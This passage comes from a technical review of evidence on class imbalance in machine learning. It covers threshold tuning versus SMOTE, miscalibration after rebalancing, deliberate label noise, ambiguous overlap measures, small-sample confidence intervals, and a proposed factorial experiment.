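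| Learner | Gain in F1, tuned threshold | Gain in F1, SMOTE and tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.035 | 0.170 |
| Random forest | 0.101 | 0.092 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.057 | 0.036 |
| Logistic regression | 0.044 | 0.005 |

SMOTE's advantage comes entirely from the neural network, since the other three learners did better with a tuned threshold alone. The network's gain may also come partly from its stopping rule. Musayev used a standard program that ends training when accuracy on held-out examples stops improving, and accuracy hardly changes while a network learns a rare class. The range of tasks is also narrow, since 30 of the 45 are artificial and the rest come from only three sources.

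Musayev's results also show that a single data set can wrongly suggest that a learner needs no adjustment for skew. Across the 45 tasks, random forests gained more from threshold tuning than any other learner did. But on a well-known set of 284,807 card transactions, 492 of them fraudulent, an untreated random forest had an F1-score of 0.861, tuning the threshold did not help, and SMOTE lowered the score.

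### The cost to predicted probabilities

Balancing the training data multiplies the predicted odds of the minority class by the original imbalance ratio. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) measured this effect on logistic regression models that estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Of the 3,369 women studied, 20% had a malignant tumour.

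The models had an AUC of 0.79 to 0.80 with or without rebalancing. At a threshold of 0.5, the models trained without rebalancing found about 30% of the malignant tumours, with a specificity of 96%. Rebalancing raised recall to about 70% and lowered specificity to about 76%. Lowering the threshold to 0.192, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, had about the same effect.

After rebalancing, however, the predicted probabilities were much too high. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues measured this with the calibration intercept, the amount one must add to the predicted log odds to make them right on average. It was close to zero for the untreated models and between −1.32 and −1.50 for the rebalanced ones. The value expected in theory is the negative logarithm of the 4.2:1 class ratio in the training data, or about −1.44. With an error of that size, a woman whose true risk is 10%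 would get a prediction of about 32%, and a doctor who refers patients above 30% would refer her needlessly.

Simulations with 24 combinations of sample size, number of features and minority share gave similar results. Rebalancing did not systematically raise AUC, and undersampling often lowered it. With a 1% minority, the calibration intercept after rebalancing was −4.5 or lower, close to −ln 99. Refitting the intercept on the original data nearly always corrected this miscalibration. The simulated data followed a logistic model exactly, so in theory rebalancing should not raise AUC.

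*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to other learners with real data, retraining clinical models on ten data sets covering 605,842 patients. The typical change in AUC was −0.002 with random oversampling, −0.004 with undersampling and −0.01 with SMOTE. The Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, rose by between 0.029 and 0.080. For undiagnosed diabetes, which 4% of the sample had, undersampling left XGBoost's AUC at 0.83 but raised its Brier score from 0.027 to 0.184. That is worse than the score of 0.038 from predicting a 4% risk for everyone.

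In one case, however, undersampling raised a random forest's AUC from 0.88 to 0.91 on 3.7 million blood-glucose readings from intensive care. Dangerously low readings made up 1.85% of the data, or about 68,000 examples, so a shortage of examples cannot explain why the forest had a lower AUC without undersampling. But precision averaged over all levels of recall fell from 0.22 to 0.19, so the ranking probably got worse among the highest-risk cases, where an alarm system would operate.

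### Adding wrong labels on purpose

If wrong labels harm classifiers, adding more should make matters worse. In *Learning Imbalanced Data with Beneficial Label Noise*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed that it can help if the errors are in the right place. Their method relabels some majority examples as minority, choosing those that most resemble the minority:

1. Train a classifier on the original data and record the minority probability it gives to each majority example.
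2. Convert these probabilities to *z*-scores, which measure how many standard deviations each one lies above the majority's average.
3. Relabel each majority example with probability max(tanh(*z* − *t*), 0), where *t* is a cut-off that the user tunes.
4. Train the final classifier on the altered labels.

With *t* = 3.5, an example at *z* = 4 has a 46% chance of a new label, and one below 3.5 has none.

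To see why this works, let ρ be the chance that a majority example at the new boundary gets a minority label. A classifier trained on the altered data predicts the minority wherever

*f*₁(*x*)/*f*₀(*x*) > (1 − 2ρ) × π₀/π₁,

provided that ρ is below 0.5. The relabelling therefore lowers the evidence that the classifier needs, just as a lower threshold would. Hu and colleagues also prove that F1 is highest when the threshold is half the best attainable F1-score. In the example with two Gaussian classes at *d* = 2 and a ratio of 9:1, the best F1 is 0.61, at a threshold of 0.31. Relabelling 28% of the majority examples at that boundary moves the classifier there, and recall rises from 46% to 62%.

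Accidental noise rarely moves the boundary this far. If technicians mislabelled majority examples at the same rate everywhere, they would have to mislabel 28% of them to have the same effect. Among 1,000 examples, that is about 250 errors, more than twice the number of real minority examples, and they would create false small disjuncts throughout the majority region. If the chance of relabelling an example is instead proportional to its true probability of belonging to the minority, about 50 changes are enough, most of them near the boundary. Accidents also turn minority labels into majority ones, which pushes the boundary the wrong way.

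The method needed few label changes on real images. Hu and colleagues used an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10 with 5,000 aeroplanes but only 50 trucks, and a network already trained with a technique for rare classes. They relabelled 93 of about 12,400 images, after which half of the 100 images labelled as trucks showed aeroplanes or cars. The network then recognised 79% of the trucks in the test set, up from 69%, while its recall on aeroplanes fell from 93% to 91%. On handwritten digits, where three digits had 30 examples each and the others 6,000, they raised accuracy from 89.9% to 94.8% by giving 65 images wrong labels.

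On 32 two-class data sets, the method had the best average rank for F1 and G-mean among seven treatments and an untreated baseline. Its advantage was larger where the classes overlapped more. But threshold tuning might have produced much of the gain. None of the rival treatments was a tuned threshold, and Hu and colleagues say only that the method did no harm to AUC. The method also distorts probabilities. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, the average gap between predicted confidence and actual accuracy rose from 5.4 to 9.6 percentage points. When the cut-off *t* was too low, the method relabelled so many examples that a neural network did worse than with no treatment.

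## How strong is the evidence?

Much of the evidence against blaming imbalance comes from experiments with artificial data. The review *On the joint effect of class imbalance and overlap* tabulates the designs of ten such studies published between 2004 and 2018, most of which are narrow.

| Limitation | Studies out of ten | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| One learning program | 3 | Prati, Batista and Monard; García and colleagues (one paper); Denil and Trappenberg |
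| Two features only | 7 | García and colleagues (four papers); Denil and Trappenberg; Napierała and colleagues; Stefanowski |
| A single imbalance ratio | 4 | García and colleagues (three papers); Napierała and colleagues |
| Fewer than 1,000 examples | 6 | García and colleagues (four papers); Napierała and colleagues; Stefanowski |

Only two teams, Wojciechowski and Wilk, and Mercier and colleagues, avoided all four limitations, and neither tested a ratio above 13:1. The ten tests are also not independent. García and colleagues wrote four of the papers about much the same squares, Stefanowski or Wilk worked on three more, and Mercier and colleagues reused shapes from the earlier work.

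The restriction to two features may matter a good deal. According to the review, the two studies that varied the number of features found that results generally improved as features were added, and that more imbalance or overlap then had a limited effect. With a fixed number of examples, the majority spreads thinly through the extra dimensions while the minority's clusters stay compact. This may be an artifact of how the researchers generated their data, but it means results from two features may not hold for data with 40.

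### "Overlap" means several things

The review's main criticism is that researchers have no agreed definition of overlap. Prati, Batista and Monard varied the distance between cluster centres, García and colleagues varied the shared area, and Napierała and colleagues varied the share of borderline examples. The review groups the available measures into four families, based on single features, how the classes interlock, each example's neighbours, or the data at several scales in turn.

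Measures of overlap can move in opposite directions. One example in the review has two squares that share 40% of their area, first with a class ratio of 4:1 and then with 8:1. Measured by area, the overlap stays at 40%. The share of all examples whose nearest neighbour belongs to the other class falls from about 13% to 8%, but among minority examples alone it rises from 32% to 36%.

A widely used measure, the maximum Fisher's discriminant ratio, can indicate overlap where none exists. For each feature, it divides the squared difference between the class means by the sum of the class variances. A common version of the score is 1/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the largest of these ratios, and higher scores are supposed to mean more overlap. Two Gaussian classes at *d* = 2, where the best classifier mislabels 16% of balanced data, score 0.33. Japkowicz's interval domains have no overlap, yet they score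 0.14 with two pieces and 0.99 with 32. The score rises because alternating more pieces between the classes brings the class means closer together.

Research on remedies has the same gap. The review lists 29 methods for data that are both imbalanced and overlapping. For 23 of them, the researchers who proposed the method described their test data only by the imbalance ratio. They inferred from the classifier's improvement that the method had reduced overlap, but did not measure overlap before or after.

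### What 20 minority examples can establish

Recall is a proportion, so its precision depends on the number of minority examples in the test set, however many majority examples there are. The usual 95% confidence interval takes the observed proportion *p* from *n* examples and adds and subtracts 1.96√[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*]. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, showed that this formula fails on small test sets. They were writing about tests of language models, but the statistics are the same for any yes-or-no outcome. In their simulations with 100 examples, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is

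[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

The table applies both formulas to a classifier that finds 80% of the minority examples in its test set.

| Minority test examples | Found | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 55% to 105% | 49% to 94% |
| 20 | 16 | 62% to 98% | 58% to 92% |
| 100 | 80 | 72% to 88% | 71% to 87% |
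| 1,000 | 800 | 78% to 82% | 77% to 82% |

If a classifier finds eight of ten minority-class test examples, the 95% Wilson interval for its true recall runs from 49% to 94%, while the usual normal-approximation interval has an impossible upper limit of 105%. If it finds all ten, the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%, but the usual interval shrinks to a single point at 100%.

Comparing two classifiers is harder still. Suppose one trained on balanced data finds 16 of 20 minority examples and one trained on skewed data finds 12 of the same 20. Even if the second misses the same four as the first and four more, a sign test gives a *p*-value of 0.125. Most researchers would report this as "no significant difference", although a 20-percentage-point loss in recall would matter to almost any user.

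A non-significant difference on a small test set is very weak evidence about whether imbalance does harm. If skew lowered recall from 80% to 70%, an experiment with 20 minority test examples for each classifier would detect the fall only about one time in ten. It would need about 290 for each classifier to detect it four times in five. A better way to show that imbalance is harmless is to choose the smallest loss that would matter, such as two percentage points of AUC, and show that the whole confidence interval for the loss lies below it.

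Some published null results are based on very few examples. In *A Characterization of the Combined Effects of Overlap and Imbalance*, each test set had the same size and skew as its training set, so the smallest and most skewed test sets held about one minority example each. There were ten trials. However, the paper reports a small but significant interaction between overlap and imbalance when training data are scarce, whereas Denil and Trappenberg found no strong evidence of one in 2010.

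By the same standard, chance in the test data is unlikely to explain the four-point fall in C4.5's AUC that Prati, Batista and Monard found between ratios of 4:1 and 9:1. With at least 1,000 minority examples tested in each condition, the standard error of that difference from test sampling is about 0.8 points. Their figures at 99:1 are less precise because each test fold had only ten minority examples. An AUC of 90% averaged over ten such folds has a margin of error of about four points.

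### Too few training sets

Japkowicz averaged five runs for each artificial domain and reported no significance tests. In the simplest domain at 16:1, a nearest-neighbour classifier with ten minority training examples has an expected error of 2.1%. The learned boundary depends on where those ten examples fall, so the error has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points across training sets, and adding test examples would not make up for having too few training sets. The average of five runs has a margin of error of roughly 2.6 points, and the interval would often include zero. About 70 training sets would reduce the margin to half a point.

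Japkowicz chose the best of four network sizes after the fact, and defended this by saying that every system was treated the same way. But this choice understates large errors more than small ones. Suppose that four networks are equally good and their results vary independently. With 1,000 test examples, the lowest of the four measured errors will on average be about 1.3 percentage points below the true error if that is 20%, but only about 0.5 points below if it is 2%. Skewed training sets usually gave the larger errors, so the choice probably made imbalance look slightly less harmful than it was.

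### The same data sets again and again

Experiments on real data avoid the artificial shapes, but they often reuse the same small public data sets. Napierala and Stefanowski used Haberman, which Batista and colleagues also used, and Abalone and Yeast, which Weiss and Provost also used. Some of the agreement between such studies may therefore come from peculiarities of the shared data.

Even the 374 software data sets in *When Data Quality Issues Collide* provide much less information than 374 independent ones would. Of these, 151 come from 14 projects in one repository, including 23 from the search engine Elasticsearch. Dapaah and Grabowski kept further releases of a data set only when the features had changed substantially, but data sets from the same project still share developers and much of their code. If results for two data sets from the same project have a correlation of 0.5, the 151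 provide about as much information as 26 independent ones. Some data sets may also be duplicates, because another of the three repositories also has 28 data sets from GitHub projects.

Dapaah and Grabowski also accepted data sets with as few as two examples of a class and tested each learner on a single split. If the test set contains only one defective module, recall must be either 0 or 100%. They argue that repeated splits would reduce the variance without changing the relative influence of the factors. That is reasonable for random error across many data sets, but the error is largest where defects are rarest, so the curve for imbalance is least certain where imbalance is most severe.

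### Does overlap matter more than imbalance?

We can only say that overlap matters more than imbalance if we measure both in a common unit, and the tipping points that Dapaah and Grabowski compared do not provide one. Their scores for overlap and imbalance both run from 0 to 1, but the values in between depend on arbitrary choices. For example, a class ratio of 6:1 scores 0.68 on their imbalance scale, 0.41 on a scale based on entropy, and 0.83 on one that subtracts the inverse of the ratio from 1. Dapaah and colleagues state in their 2026 protocol that equal values of the two scores do not mean equal severity.

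Measuring the harm each factor does, rather than the factor itself, gives a common unit, but the ranking then depends on how much the experimenter changes each one. The next table starts from two balanced Gaussian classes at *d* = 4 and shows how the Bayes classifier's performance changes, in percentage points, when one factor changes.

| Change | Recall | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio to 9:1 | −5 | 0 | +1 |
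| Ratio to 99:1 | −17 | 0 | +2 |
| Distance to 3 | −4 | −1 | −4 |
| Distance to 2 | −14 | −8 | −14 |

An experimenter who tested imbalance ratios up to 9:1 and distances between the classes down to 2 would conclude from recall that overlap is nearly three times as harmful as imbalance. With ratios up to 99:1, imbalance would appear more harmful than overlap. If the experimenter used AUC instead, imbalance would appear to have no effect, and with accuracy it would appear to help.

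Imbalance can have a larger effect than this in experiments with actual learners. *Revisiting Data Complexity Metrics Based on Morphology for Overlap and Imbalance* (2020) reports that raising the imbalance in artificial three-class data lowered performance even when the overlap stayed fixed. Performance also fell more steeply with increasing overlap when the data were more imbalanced. These results fit Denil and Trappenberg's conclusion that the combination is especially harmful, but not the claim that imbalance does nothing by itself.

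One way to build a common scale is to estimate how much better a classifier would do on the same problem with balanced classes. The *Bayes Imbalance Impact Index* (2019) compares each minority example's estimated chance of being recognised in the actual data with its chance in a balanced version, then averages the results over the class. An example with an 80% probability of belonging to the minority in balanced data has a 31% probability at 9:1. A matching index for overlap could compare the data with a version whose classes are separate. But an index based on the Bayes classifier mainly measures the shift in the boundary, which a lower threshold would undo. It would miss the harm to a neural network that trains badly on imbalanced data.

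### The protocol of June 2026

Dapaah and colleagues have published a protocol that addresses several of these problems. They will change only the training data, so every version of a data set has the same test examples. To vary imbalance, they will first copy minority examples until the classes are equal in size, then draw fewer and fewer minority examples from that enlarged pool. To add overlap, they will first remove examples whose labels differ from their neighbours' labels, then move examples only from the quarter of each class closest to the other class.

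They will use their measurements after each change to calculate a coupling ratio, which is the unintended change in one score divided by the intended change in the other. They will flag any condition where this ratio reaches 0.5 and check whether their conclusions hold without the flagged conditions. They will also try the two changes in reverse order on up to ten data sets. They decided in advance how they will interpret the results, and if few stable patterns appear, they will report that as a finding.

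The coupling ratio is a good idea, but its overlap score, N1, makes it hard to interpret. If two classes are completely mixed along one feature and all the examples are distinct, moving from 1:1 to 5:1 raises the imbalance score from 0 to 0.62 and lowers N1 from 0.75 to 0.42. The coupling ratio is 0.54, so the condition is flagged even though only the class frequencies have changed.

The effect on absolute rarity will also differ between data sets. With 500 majority and 50 minority training examples, the enlarged pool holds about ten copies of each minority example, so a draw of 100 still includes about 45 of the 50 originals. The ratio changes while the information about the minority class hardly does, as it should in a good test. With 250 minority examples, the same draw includes only about 90 of them, so the ratio and absolute rarity change together. The artificial overlap may also act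 partly like label noise because the moved examples keep their labels, as Dapaah and colleagues acknowledge.

The study is designed to draw conclusions about gradients, weights and errors during training, not to settle whether imbalance lowers performance. It will report test results only as context. Each network will train five times from different random starting points, but on the same split of the data, so the repetitions will not show how much the results depend on the sample. No results had appeared by early December 2026.

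### A design that would answer the objections

A more decisive experiment would start with artificial data, where the best attainable score is known, and vary the factors in every combination.

| Factor | Settings | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Minority training examples | 50, 200, 800 | measures absolute rarity |
| Majority examples per minority example | 1, 9, 99 | measures the ratio with the minority held fixed |
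| Best attainable AUC | 0.999, 0.95, 0.85 | defines overlap independently of the ratio |
| Features | 2, 50 | goes beyond flat data |
| Minority subconcepts | one, or four of unequal size | measures the effect of small subgroups |
| Wrong minority labels in training | none, 10% | measures label noise |

These settings make 216 combinations. With 70 fresh training sets for each and five learning programs, the experimenters would train about 76,000 models, far fewer than the 5.5 million that Folleco and colleagues trained. They should keep the same minority examples while the majority grows, so that they compare matched training sets. Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué said they varied only the ratio, but they did so by removing minority examples from balanced data. At 100:1, this cut the total number of examples, and therefore the number per feature, by nearly half.

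A test set of 10,000 examples from each class would give recall to within one percentage point, and anyone could use the results to calculate precision and F1 for any class frequencies. The experimenters should choose all settings on separate validation data and train each neural network both for a standard time and for ten times as long. They should report results at a threshold of 0.5 and at a tuned threshold, and compare every score with the Bayes classifier's score on the same measure to distinguish a failure of learning from unavoidable error.

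Nobody knows the best attainable score on real data, but a large data set still allows the most important comparison. The 3.7 million blood-glucose readings in the study by Andersen and colleagues include about 68,000 dangerously low ones. The data are enough for 70 separate training sets with 200 low readings each, even at a ratio of 99:1, with plenty left for testing, provided that all readings from one patient stay in the same set. Adding majority readings to each training set would change the ratio without changing the labels or the underlying overlap. Experimenters could increase the overlap by shuffling the values of an informative feature among the examples, which removes the feature's information about the class but keeps the class frequencies and the number of features the same.
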